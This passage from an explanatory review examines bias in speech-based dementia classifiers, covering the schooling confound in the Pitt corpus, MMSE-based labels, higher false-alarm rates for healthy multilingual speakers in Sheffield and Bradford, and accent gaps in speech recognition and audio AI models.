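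The organisers also reduced the background noise, another possible shortcut. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a gap between results on the original, noisy Pitt recordings, where one classifier reached 94.2% accuracy, and on cleaned versions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

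A second competition, ADReSSo, provided audio without transcripts. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, used age and sex to estimate each person's probability of being a patient, then selected two groups with similar probabilities. *VoxCog* (2026) reports that the released set contains 237 people, 166 for training and 71 for testing, and describes them all as native English speakers.

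Neither competition paper reports the speakers' education. The 2020 paper mentions education only in connection with an Italian study that used it as a classifier input. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2023) address it directly in a third paper, *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*. They matched English speakers by age and sex for a competition that tested classifiers on Greek, and write that they "did not need to adjust for education" because it correlates with age and gender.

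Matching the Pitt patients and controls on age and sex probably wouldn't close the schooling gap between them, because it removes only the part of the gap that age and sex explain. The patients were 7.6 years older than the controls, so age could explain the whole 2.2-year schooling gap only if each extra year of age meant 0.29 fewer years at school. That would require a correlation of about −0.83 between age and schooling within each group, which is implausibly strong. With a correlation of −0.3, matching for age would leave a gap of 1.4 years, and schooling alone would still give an AUC of about 0.63. The groups' shares of women differ too little for matching on sex to change these results much.

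One of the organisers had co-written a paper urging researchers to take the better approach of balancing their groups for sex, age and education. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease* (De la Fuente Garcia, Ritchie and Luz, 2020), found only one study that reported balancing all three.

Some researchers see less need for this if a classifier uses only sound. In *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection*, Niemelä, von Bonsdorff and colleagues (2026) call such methods "largely independent of language, educational background, and cultural factors". They give the age and sex of their 291 Pitt speakers but not their schooling, and they don't test the claim. The claim may be true of some measures of voice quality, but their features also reflect pauses and hesitation. In Hong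 Kong, people with less schooling spoke more slowly in four of five tasks.

### How the MMSE can enter the labels

The Pitt corpus's labels may also be biased, because MMSE scores depend on schooling. If a low score helped determine who was labelled a patient, a classifier could learn the test's bias along with the diagnosis.

Patients in Pittsburgh had to have a history of worsening cognition and daily functioning, and an abnormal result on the neurologist's mental status examination. Becker and colleagues don't identify this examination as the MMSE, and they can't have required a low MMSE total, because six patients scored above 26. Two of the six had a perfect 30 and declined dramatically over the following years. But brief mental status examinations tend to ask similar questions, so schooling may still have had some influence on who counted as a patient.

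The requirement of decline limits that influence, since it excludes healthy people who have always scored poorly. The diagnoses can also be checked directly against a long series of cognitive tests that the team gave everyone but did not use to select patients. The team used the controls' results to calculate the expected score for a person of a given age, education and sex, and it counted an area of cognition as impaired if someone fell further below their expected score than 95% of controls did. By this standard, 93% of the patients were impaired in at least two of five areas. Autopsies confirmed Alzheimer's disease in 43 of 50 patients. The patients' diagnoses are therefore good, and schooling can't account for many of them.

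The controls are a bigger problem because none scored below 26 on the MMSE, and 26 was the median for Americans with five to eight years of schooling in the 1993 norms. A classifier trained on this corpus therefore has no examples of healthy people who score 22 or 24, though such scores are common among healthy people with little schooling.

Some researchers label speakers by a test score instead of the clinical diagnosis. Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, labelled Pitt speakers as impaired if their MMSE score was below 24. The healthy controls scored so high that this rule is unlikely to have labelled any of them as impaired, but it does affect which patients are included. The unimpaired group averaged 29, so the researchers appear to have left out patients who scored 24 or more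 rather than counting them as unimpaired. Well-educated patients are more likely to score that high, so leaving them out would tend to widen the schooling gap between the groups.

The same rule would do more harm in a sample of the general public. In the invented MMSE example from earlier, a cutoff of 24 flagged 16% of healthy people and 91% of patients among those with little schooling, compared with 1% and 63% among those with much schooling. Suppose a developer uses this cutoff to label 1,000 people from each group, of whom 100 in each are ill. Among people with little schooling, 235 would be labeled "impaired", including 144 who are healthy. Among people with much schooling, 72 would be labeled "impaired", including 9 who are healthy. A classifier that reproduced all these labels would appear to be 100% accurate, but it would raise 16 times as many false alarms among people with little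 schooling as among people with much schooling.

The competitions also asked entrants to predict the MMSE score from speech. The organisers' best systems had a typical error of about five points. The more accurately a system predicts the score, the more faithfully it reproduces whatever effect schooling has on it.

*Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) relabeled its training speakers according to their performance on cognitive tests. Classifiers trained on the new labels matched clinical diagnoses of other people better than classifiers trained on the original labels did. For people with little schooling, a method like this helps only if the test scores account for education, as the Pittsburgh team's did.

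### Two language models and a balanced subset

Xiao, Christensen and Goetze (2025), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models*, dealt with the schooling gap by selecting Pitt transcripts so that patients and controls were balanced for years of education as well as for age and sex. They used 228 transcripts for training and 98 for testing, half from patients. They excluded every ADReSS transcript and kept each speaker out of one set if they appeared in the other.

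Their method uses two copies of Mistral-7B, an openly available language model. They trained one on patients' descriptions of the picture and the other on controls' descriptions. Each copy then estimates how predictable a new transcript is, word by word. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a transcript of *N* words is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ)),

where *P*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means that the transcript looks more like the model's training data.

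The classifier compares the two values with the score (log PPL_control − log PPL_patient) / log PPL_control. If a transcript has a perplexity of 25 under the control model and 20 under the patient model, the score is 0.07, and because it is positive, the transcript looks more like a patient's. The team repeated the training 50 times with different random settings and compared the method with two others. One used GPT-2, an older language model, in the same way, and the other looked for four-character sequences that help distinguish patients from controls.

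| Average accuracy | ADReSS (balanced for age and sex) | New subset (also balanced for education) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired Mistral models | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| Paired GPT-2 models | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Runs of four characters | 82.8% | 75.8% |

These accuracies apply at the threshold where false alarms and missed patients are equally common, so the Mistral models wrongly flagged about 14% of controls in ADReSS and 15% in the new subset.

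The comparison can't show how much schooling contributed to the drop of 1.8 points. The two test sets contain different people, and with only 48 and 98 transcripts, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 points in either direction. The new subset also had twice as much training data, which may have hidden a larger drop. The ADReSS figure is uncertain too. *NarraSpace* (Li, Sun and Nakamura, 2026) reran the method and got an average of about 81%. For its own classifier, which had almost the same average, the paper gives a 95% interval of 71% to 90%, calculated from the 48 test speakers.

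On the new subset, the models were right about 85% of the time even though patients and controls had similar amounts of schooling, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than schooling. Balancing the groups by schooling also means that a model no longer gains accuracy in training by treating signs of low schooling as signs of disease.

Even with balanced training data, a classifier that relies on how much of a picture people describe will wrongly flag healthy people with little schooling more often than healthy people with more schooling, because those with little schooling tend to describe less. Xiao and colleagues don't report errors by level of schooling, so their results can't show whether this happened.

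The team used its trained models to generate descriptions of the picture. The control model's descriptions had full, grammatical sentences and accurate word choices, while the patient model's had broken-off and restarted words. In Italy, healthy people with more schooling also produced more complete sentences and fewer wrong words. The models therefore seem to have learned a standard of healthy speech that fits educated people best.

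The combined Mistral models' mistakes on ADReSS included wrongly flagging three healthy people. Two of them had MMSE scores below the control average, and the team suggests that their cognition may have been closer to the patients'. Less schooling could also explain both a slightly lower MMSE score and a plainer description. The models' scores correlate strongly with the MMSE (−0.71), which counts in their favour, but sharing the test's education bias would also strengthen that correlation.

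### Errors by sex and age, but not by schooling

Gulzar and colleagues reported results separately for impaired and unimpaired speakers. They used recordings of 229 Pitt speakers, 139 of them impaired, and analyzed only the sound. They extracted features with Wav2Vec 2.0, a neural network trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks to represent speech as long lists of numbers. An ordinary classifier then learned which patterns in those numbers go with impairment. The best version correctly identified 83.3% of impaired speakers and 77.8% of unimpaired speakers, for an average of 80.6%, which the paper calls unweighted average recall. Two traditional sets of acoustic features reached 63% and about 50%, the second no better than guessing.

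To compare groups, the team used the same Wav2Vec features with a different classifier. They tested all the speakers, then a sample with equal numbers of impaired and unimpaired people, then one that also had equal numbers of men and women.

| Unimpaired people wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Aged 65 or under | Aged 66 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All speakers | 14% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
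| Balanced by diagnosis | 15% | 28% | 16% | 31% |
| Balanced by diagnosis and sex | 14% | 27% | 21% | 20% |

The gap between men and women was 18 percentage points among all speakers and 13 points after balancing. The largest gap between age groups was 15 points. The paper's abstract describes younger people as more at risk of being misclassified, but healthy older people had more false alarms in the first two samples. The abstract's claim fits the AUCs better, which were 0.75 for younger people and 0.83 for older people in the last sample, where the two groups had almost identical false alarm rates.

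The sex gap is also uncertain. Each test set had only about 27 unimpaired people, about 15 of them women, so the 18-point gap amounts to fewer than three women. The team averaged results over five random splits, but all five drew on the same speakers. When they repeated the analysis with another layer of the network and another classifier, women had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than men among all speakers (22% against 25%), and the gap reappeared only in the last sample. The team suggests that the network inherited the bias from an imbalance in its audiobook recordings, but they didn't test this, and the makers of the collection had tried to balance it by sex.

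Schooling could explain some of these differences, particularly the one between age groups, because older Americans in the 1980s had generally spent less time in school. The paper does not analyze its results by education, although TalkBank supplies a demographic spreadsheet with the corpus.

Even such an analysis could give only a rough answer about people with little schooling, because the corpus has few such controls. If the controls' schooling follows a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about six to ten of them had ten years or less. A test set with 30% of the controls would include two or three of these.

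## False alarms among healthy multilingual speakers in Sheffield and Bradford

Many older people in Britain speak English as an additional language, and a speech test for British clinics has to work for them too. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) at the University of Sheffield built such a test and checked how often it wrongly flags healthy multilingual speakers as impaired. In *Can we trust AI to detect healthy multilingual English speakers*, they found that their best classifiers flagged about a third of these speakers, compared with 13% of healthy people who speak only English.

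### Fourteen questions from a virtual agent

People take the CognoMemory test (formerly CognoSpeak) on a laptop or tablet. A virtual agent asks 14 questions in a fixed order while the software records the answers. Some questions are conversational, such as what has been in the news recently, or which school the person went to and when they left. There are also two fluency tasks (naming animals and naming words that begin with P), two pictures to describe, one of them the Cookie Theft, and a short passage to read aloud.

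In *CognoSpeak*, Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested early classifiers on 126 people. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of patients a classifier finds with the share of flagged people who are patients. The best classifier based on words scored 0.87, and the best based on sound scored 0.72. Most of the participants were white British, and none of the patients was known to belong to an ethnic minority.

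The team recruited multilingual speakers through Somali, Chinese and South Asian community centres in Sheffield and a South Asian centre in Bradford. Staff from each community, known as research champions, found participants and helped them take the test. The team first looked for people over 50, but too few older members spoke enough English, so it opened the study to healthy adults of all ages. The team found nobody with both cognitive impairment and enough English to finish the test, so every multilingual participant was healthy.

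### One in three

The full study had 1,395 participants and 263 hours of speech. The main training group was 974 people who spoke only English: 56 with dementia, 150 with MCI and 768 healthy people aged roughly 55 to 80. The team tested its classifiers on six other groups of healthy people.

| Healthy test group | People | Average age | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | Wrongly flagged (estimate) |
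| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older monolingual | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 9 |
| Younger monolingual | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 20 |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 20 |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 13 |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 16 |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 18 |

In total, the classifiers wrongly flagged 29 of 219 monolingual speakers (13.2%) and 67 of 202 multilingual speakers (33.2%). The relative risk, which is one rate divided by the other, is

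(67/202) / (29/219) ≈ 2.5.

The odds ratio compares the number of people flagged with the number cleared in each group:

(67/135) / (29/190) ≈ 3.25,

with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.3. The odds ratio is larger because false alarms were common, and it would be a mistake to read it as "three times as likely". The gap in percentage points is 20, with an interval of roughly 12 to 28.

The team estimated these counts by multiplying each group's percentage by its size and rounding, so 35% of 50 people became 18. The rounding has little effect, but the interval is only approximate because its formula assumes one classification per person, whereas the team averaged the percentages across three language models.

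Age doesn't explain the gap, because the Somali group was the youngest and had the most false alarms, while monolinguals in their eighties had relatively few. The paper reports no significant differences between the younger monolingual group and the multilingual groups, but its averages and spreads imply that their ages did differ. The Somali speakers were about seven years younger than the younger monolinguals, and the Chinese speakers were nearly eight years older.

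Undiagnosed illness is an equally poor explanation. The participants took several paper tests, and nearly everyone passed the two designed for people from different cultures.

The team's training method should have helped the multilingual speakers. For each test group, the team added four fifths of the group to the training data, tested the classifier on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had tested everyone. A classifier for the Somali group therefore learned from about 43 Somali speakers, all labelled healthy. It could have learned to treat signs of a Somali background as signs of health, which would have lowered the false alarm rate without making the classifier any better at recognising the disease.

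Having healthy Somali speakers in the training data probably helped only a little. The team gave rarer diagnoses more weight in training so that the classifier wouldn't label everyone healthy. If the weights were inversely proportional to group size, as is usual, one person with dementia counted as much as 14 or 15 healthy people, and the 43 Somali speakers together counted about as much as three people with dementia. Still, any effect should have been in the Somali speakers' favour, so a classifier trained without any healthy Somali speakers might well do worse.

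In *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this. They tested 200 healthy adults from the same four centres, apparently with classifiers that had not been trained on any of them. The language models wrongly flagged about 48% of these people and 12% of monolinguals. But these models classified people only as healthy or impaired and used different transcription software, so the missing training examples may not fully explain the higher rate.

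### Words, sound and the fluency tasks

Pahar and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of classifier. Two were support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates labelled groups. One used acoustic features, and the other used word counts from automatic transcripts. The third kind was language models that the team trained further on the transcripts. Across the six healthy groups, average accuracy was 67% for acoustic features, 71% for word counts and 73% for the language models.

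The sound-based classifier made the most errors overall, but it showed no significant difference between monolingual and multilingual speakers, while both kinds of word-based classifier did. Choosing a classifier is therefore difficult, because the most accurate kind was also among the most biased.

The team also ran 42 separate comparisons, one for each of the 14 questions with each of the three kinds of classifier. The gap was significant at the 5% level in 12 of them, all involving word-based classifiers. This means a gap so large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. Both kinds of word-based classifier showed a gap on the questions about the news and school, on both fluency tasks and on the reading passage.

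With 42 comparisons, about two should pass the 5% level by chance, and the team did not correct for this. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a level of about 0.12%. Only two results pass it, both from fluency tasks. Twelve results pass the 5% level, far more than chance would usually produce, so the bias probably isn't confined to fluency, but the evidence for any other single question is weak.

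Healthy people produce fewer words in a second language, much as patients do, so a gap on the fluency tasks is unsurprising. Illingworth, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a more equitable language‐based automated assessment of cognition* that Somali speakers scored lower than monolinguals on both fluency tasks. They point out that Somali has no P sound, which was an extra problem on the letter task. Asked for words beginning with P, one participant answered "Book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". Under the usual rules, only one of those six words counts.

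The choice of category matters too. In the 2026 comparison with paper tests, scores on CognoMemory's animal task rose with English proficiency (a correlation of 0.45). Scores on a task from one of the paper tests, which asked for things sold in a supermarket, had a much weaker correlation with proficiency (0.14) that wasn't statistically significant. People who have lived in England for years have to learn the words for things they buy, but can manage without the names of many animals. Replacing the animal task would be easy, but someone would first have to check that the supermarket task detects dementia equally well in this setting.

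The gap on the reading passage is more surprising. Everyone reads the same text, so a word-based classifier can distinguish two readers only if one of them misreads a word or the software transcribes one incorrectly.

Pahar and colleagues conclude that transcription quality alone doesn't explain the bias, because word error rates did not differ significantly between monolingual and multilingual speakers. The classifiers used transcripts from the NeMo transcription system, which had an error rate of 39% for healthy monolinguals and for Chinese speakers, 37% for South Asians in Bradford, and 43% for Somali speakers and for South Asians in Sheffield. Another system, Whisper, had a 60% error rate for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolinguals. The 2026 comparison with paper tests used Whisper, and its word-count classifier did worst with the Somali group, flagging 55% of them.

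The NeMo figures suggest that transcription is not the main cause, but they don't rule it out as a contributor. The team could measure errors only for speakers whose recordings had been transcribed by people, and these included just eight South Asian speakers in Bradford and six in Sheffield. An overall error rate also gives a dropped "um" the same weight as a dropped "giraffe", though only the missing animal lowers the score on the animal task. All three transcription systems made the most errors on the fluency tasks, where the evidence of bias was also strongest.

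### Place names and prime ministers

To see how the groups' answers differed, the team looked for distinctive words in replies to the questions about the news and school. It used a measure called TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a word occurs in an answer by

log(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of answers and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every answer scores zero, because log 1 is 0. If "Lahore" appears in 10 of 1,000 answers, its count is multiplied by log 100, or about 4.6.

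Among people with dementia, the highest-scoring words included many place names, such as Harcourt. Healthy people also mentioned places, but their highest-scoring words included "inquiry" and the names of British prime ministers. South Asian multilingual speakers often named places connected with their lives, such as Pakistan and Lahore.

This suggests how a cultural difference could cause a false alarm. A person with dementia who is asked about the news may be unable to recall any and talk about home instead, so a classifier could learn to treat politicians' names as a sign of health and place names as a sign of illness. A healthy woman who follows the news from Pakistan could then give a full and correct answer that resembles a patient's. She would also almost certainly name the place where she grew up if asked about her school.

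The analysis doesn't show that any classifier works this way. TF-IDF identifies words that are distinctive of a group's answers, but it doesn't measure whether those words affect a classifier's output. The paper reports no experiment that tests this, such as replacing "Lahore" with "Leeds" in a transcript and checking whether the classification changes.

### The same speakers, judged by classifiers trained in Pittsburgh

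Pahar and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Pitt corpus, the American recordings from the 1980s, and tested them on the Sheffield and Bradford participants' descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. Accuracy averaged 70% for monolingual and 58% for multilingual speakers. Everyone tested was healthy, so the false alarm rates averaged 30% and 42%.

The paper calls this bias stronger than the one in classifiers trained on British recordings. The gap of 12 percentage points is narrower than the main result of 20, but the main result comes from the language models, whereas the Pitt figure averages all three kinds of classifier and uses one picture. It is better to compare results on that picture, where all three kinds, including the sound-based classifier, showed a significant gap after training on Pitt. After training on CognoMemory recordings, only the language models showed one, and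 it was barely significant.

So the apparent fairness of acoustic features depended on the training data. A classifier trained only on old recordings of Americans might treat an unfamiliar accent, a different microphone or background noise as a sign of disease. The Pitt classifiers also seem to have been trained without any healthy multilingual speakers. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most.

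A classifier that performs well on a new set of recordings isn't necessarily fair. *Automatic detection of early cognitive decline using multimodal feature fusion* (Pahar, Mirheidari and Illingworth, 2025) describes a classifier trained on CognoMemory that reached an F1 score of 0.89 on the Pitt corpus. From that score alone, a developer might reasonably think the system worked almost anywhere.

### Language, schooling or the room

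The multilingual and monolingual groups differed in much more than language. The 2026 false alarm study doesn't report either group's schooling or adjust for it, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of education.

The comparison with paper tests recorded an average of 13.9 years of schooling for the people from the community centres, close to the 14.3 of the Pitt controls, so very little schooling can't be the main reason for so many false alarms. But group averages ranged from 12.2 years among South Asians in Sheffield to 16.0 in the Chinese group, and schooling varied widely among the Somali speakers. A year of school in wartime Somalia may also have taught much less than a year in Hong Kong.

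Illingworth and colleagues estimated that each extra year of education raised these participants' MoCA scores by 0.23 points, and that each step on a five-step scale of English proficiency raised them by 0.68. Four more years at school would add about 0.9 points, and moving from basic English to first-language level would add about 2.7. Neither paper analyses the classifiers' errors in the same way. This would be worth doing because the speakers' English varied a great deal. Only 8 of the 200 were rated "basic", while 95 were rated fluent or first language. If fluent speakers had false alarms nearly as often as the others, limited English could not be the main cause.

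Even then, a comparison with the monolinguals would also require data on the monolinguals' schooling. Other researchers may have trouble filling this gap. *PROCESS-2* (2026), a public release of recordings from 400 people who took the test, lists age, gender, diagnosis and some speakers' MMSE scores in its description of the data, but does not mention schooling there.

The classifiers may still get information about schooling, because the virtual agent asks people which school they went to and when they left. If patients in the training group tended to leave school younger, a word-based classifier could pick that up directly from their answers. This was one of the questions on which both kinds of word-based classifier showed a gap.

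Recording conditions also differed. The monolingual participants came from all over the country, while many of the multilingual participants took the test in busy community centres, often with someone helping them. The team mentions background noise and other people's speech as common problems. Noise probably isn't the main explanation, because the team's measure of it was similar for every group and the sound-based classifier showed no overall gap. But a helper's words could still be transcribed as the participant's own, and a measure of loudness would not detect that.

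The evidence about regional accents is weaker than the paper suggests. The classifiers labelled 25% of South Asians in Sheffield as having dementia, against 7% in Bradford, a difference of only about nine people. The paper attributes this to the South Yorkshire accent, but the Somali and Chinese speakers also lived in Sheffield, and the classifiers labelled only 12% and 10% of them as having dementia. South Asians in Sheffield also had about two years less schooling than those in Bradford, which could explain the gap. The distinction between MCI and dementia is unreliable too, since the team's best F1 score for sorting people into three groups in its 2025 study was only 0.54.

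In the comparison with paper tests, the sound-based classifier showed the reverse pattern, wrongly flagging 36% of South Asians in Bradford but only 5% in Sheffield. Accent could explain the difference, but so could the equipment or the room, because each community had its own centre. Recording people with both accents in the same room would help separate these explanations.

### Did the classifiers inherit the paper tests' bias?

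The 2026 false alarm study doesn't compare the MoCA's false alarms with the classifiers', although most of the multilingual participants took the MoCA and the two could have been compared in the same people. Instead, it converts the MoCA scores to MMSE scores and predicts those from speech. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.50 points for monolingual speakers and 2.39 for multilingual speakers.

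The larger error is evidence that the predictions were less precise, but it doesn't show that they were too low. If a healthy Somali speaker scores 23 because the test is hard in a second language, and the program predicts 26, the prediction is off by three points but may reflect that person's health more accurately than the score does. The monolingual figure is also unreliable, because it averages the errors for the older and younger groups, and only five people in the younger group had a score to predict.

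Illingworth and colleagues made the more useful comparison. All their participants took the MoCA, the RUDAS and the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE), a longer test that includes the RUDAS. The table gives the share of healthy people each method wrongly flagged, with the classifiers' rates for multilingual speakers averaged over the four communities. Illingworth and colleagues don't report monolinguals' results on the three paper tests. But each test's gap (the multilingual rate minus the monolingual rate) can't be larger than its multilingual rate, because the monolingual rate can't be below zero.

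| Method | Multilingual speakers flagged | Monolingual speakers flagged | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCA, score below 26 | 47.5% | Not reported | At most 47.5 |
| MoCA, score below 23 | 19.5% | Not reported | At most 19.5 |
| RUDAS | 3.5% | Not reported | At most 3.5 |
| MCE | 2% | Not reported | At most 2 |
| Classifier using sound | 17% | 14% | 3 |
| Classifier using word counts | 48% | 14% | 34 |
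| Language models | 48% | 12% | 36 |

The language models flagged about as many healthy multilingual speakers as the MoCA did at its standard cutoff. The paper presents this as an argument for the technology, since clinics already use the MoCA. But bias depends on the gap between multilingual and monolingual speakers, which was 36 points for the language models. For the MoCA's gap to be as wide, it would have to flag fewer than about 12% of comparable monolinguals. It wrongly flagged 13% of the healthy volunteers in its original Montreal study and far more in later American ones. The language models therefore probably amplified the MoCA's bias, though the people in those studies were older than most of the monolinguals here.

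With the lower MoCA cutoff, the comparison doesn't depend on that guess. The MoCA's gap can't exceed 19.5 points, so both word-based classifiers had a wider gap. They also did much worse than the RUDAS and the MCE. The sound-based classifier's gap averaged only 3 points, but its rate in Bradford was high.

Conventional cognitive tests can also produce wide gaps. Illingworth and colleagues cite a review in which the MMSE wrongly flagged 42% of Black people and 6% of white people, also a gap of 36 points. The review covered different people and compared them by race instead of language, so it is weak evidence on whether the classifiers amplified bias here.

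The likely causes of the bias, whatever its size, are the tasks themselves, the transcription, and a training group in which every example of disease came from someone who spoke only English. Biased diagnoses of multilingual patients can't have caused it, because the training data included no multilingual patients, only multilingual speakers labelled healthy.

The papers also do not report whether the MoCA and the classifiers flagged the same people. If each independently flagged 48% of the 200, both would flag about 46 of the same people by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the same factor, such as limited English or little schooling, affected both results, while a small overlap would suggest that the classifiers had introduced new false alarms among people who had passed the MoCA.

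Nobody knows how many multilingual patients any of these methods would detect. A program that called everyone healthy would be 100% accurate on a test group of healthy people. The sound-based classifier is better than such a program, but Pahar and colleagues' early results suggest that it misses more patients than the word-based ones do. The RUDAS and the MCE may also have cleared nearly everyone partly because they are easy. Raising the classifiers' threshold for multilingual speakers would reduce false alarms, but without recordings from multilingual patients, no one can say how many cases of dementia they would then miss.

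## Accent in speech recognition and in AI models that rate speech

The multilingual speakers in Sheffield and Bradford differed from the monolinguals in accent, vocabulary, schooling and recording conditions, so their false alarms don't isolate the effect of accent. An experiment could isolate it by keeping the words the same and changing only the voice. Experiments of this kind have mostly tested general-purpose AI models on other tasks, such as answering questions and giving advice.

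Many AI systems transcribe speech and then analyse the text, so a strong accent may lead to a faulty transcript. Newer audio models process the sound directly, and their output can vary with accent even when they recognise every word correctly.

### The same words in different voices

Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise method, in which listeners judge the character or ability of speakers from recordings in different dialects or languages. In the classic version, one person makes all the recordings without the listeners knowing, so their judgements can't reflect differences between people.

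Researchers now run similar experiments on AI models. In these experiments, differences in word choice can't explain a gap in scores between accents, but how to interpret the gap depends on the task. An English test may reasonably grade pronunciation, while an interview score shouldn't depend on accent if the speaker is easy to understand.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices to give audio models the same requests in six accents, for a total of 2,880 exchanges. A language model rated the replies, and average helpfulness did not differ significantly by accent. When the rating model had to pick the least helpful reply from a set, it chose the reply to the Eastern European accent in 52 of 238 sets and the reply to the Chinese accent in 45. Random choice would give each accent about 40, and one of the six could easily reach 52 by luck. The gap was wider for one audio model,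 LFM2-Audio, whose replies to the Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its replies to the Eastern European one. Replies were about equally polite across accents, so a check for rudeness would have missed any bias in the advice.

Cloned voices give the experimenter control but may not sound like real speakers. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people, including a collection in which everyone reads the same paragraph. It measured bias with a version of total variation distance, which compares how often a model gives each possible answer to two groups:

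TVD = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of the two groups that get answer *i*. If a model recommends a course to 60% of one group and 50% of another, and a different course to everyone else, the distance is 0.1.

The accent bias was largest when models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. On a second collection of recordings, with 24 speakers, the average scores for these tasks were 8.25 and 1.97 on the study's scale. The models ranked similarly by bias on both collections (a rank correlation of 0.76), so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to the particular voices used. The low score for candidate review is mildly encouraging because that task is more like assessing a patient than giving advice is. But a model that treats accents alike when it reviews applicants might still be biased when it looks for signs of dementia.

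Models can also be less accurate for some accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two models that hold live spoken conversations, one from OpenAI and one from Google.

| Spoken questions answered correctly | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented English | 89.6% | 91.2% |
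| Mandarin-accented English | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers for the Mandarin accent as for the American one, a gap of about 5 points each. The gaps between age bands were smaller, at 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found much smaller differences between American, British and Indian accents on spoken multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, accuracy stayed between 78.75% and 80.5% for men and women with all three accents, while changing the order of the answer options shifted it by up to 5.25 points. The two studies partly agree, because the first also found a fairly small gap for Indian English. The first study's largest gaps were for Spanish and Mandarin accents, which the second did not test in English.

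Neither result transfers easily to a verbal fluency test. A model that misrecognizes one word of a question can often infer the meaning from the rest, and multiple-choice options narrow the possibilities further. A list of animals provides far less context, so if someone says "otter" and the model transcribes it as "order", the surrounding words may not be enough to correct the mistake.

### Which speakers the software mishears

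Speech recognition error rates vary widely between accents. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, report large differences in error rates across 26 accent groups for two widely used systems, Whisper and Seamless-M4T. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* reports that an experimental recogniser trained on English audiobooks had a word error rate, on recordings of real speakers, of 16.1% for its best accent group and 28.7% for its worst.

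Native speakers can have the same problem. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large American companies and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the systems must have had trouble with pronunciation. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) found gaps between ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest, the largest for African American speakers. It also traced these gaps mainly to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

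Part of the cause lies in how developers train these systems. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that supplies few recordings has little influence on the result. Suppose 95% of the training speech is in one accent and 5% in another. A system with error rates of 10% and 40% has an average of 11.5%, while one with rates of 12% and 20% has an average of 12.4%. Ordinary training prefers the first system, although it is far worse for the smaller group. One of the methods that Swain and colleagues use, Group-DRO, instead looks for the settings *θ* that give

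min over *θ* of max over *g* of *L*(*θ*, *g*),

where *L*(*θ*, *g*) is the average error for group *g*. It would choose the second system, because its worst group does better.

Speech recognition can improve for one accent group without getting worse for others. The repair method in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* lowered the audiobook recogniser's error rate for every accent group. The rates for the best and worst groups fell to 14.9% and 23.5%, which still left a gap of 8.6 points.

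Cognitive impairment also makes speech harder to transcribe. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia. Errors were more common when people spoke quietly or when their voices had more shimmer, which is small variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) compared three recognisers on a collection of German recordings. All made more errors for people with MCI than for healthy people, and the most for people with dementia. The paper attributes this partly to hesitations, long pauses and short, fragmentary answers. Reading a story aloud and describing a picture produced the fewest errors, probably because continuous speech gives the software more context.

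### How a faulty transcript can resemble a patient's

Different transcription errors push a result in different directions.

| What the software does | What the transcript then shows | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a noun or verb | Fewer animals or picture details | False alarm |
| Substitutes a similar-sounding word | A wrong or irrelevant word, such as "store" for "stool" | False alarm |
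| Ends a sentence in the wrong place | Short, incomplete sentences | False alarm |
| Invents words during a pause | Statements that have nothing to do with the picture | False alarm |
| Leaves out "um" and false starts | Smoother speech than the person produced | Missed patient |

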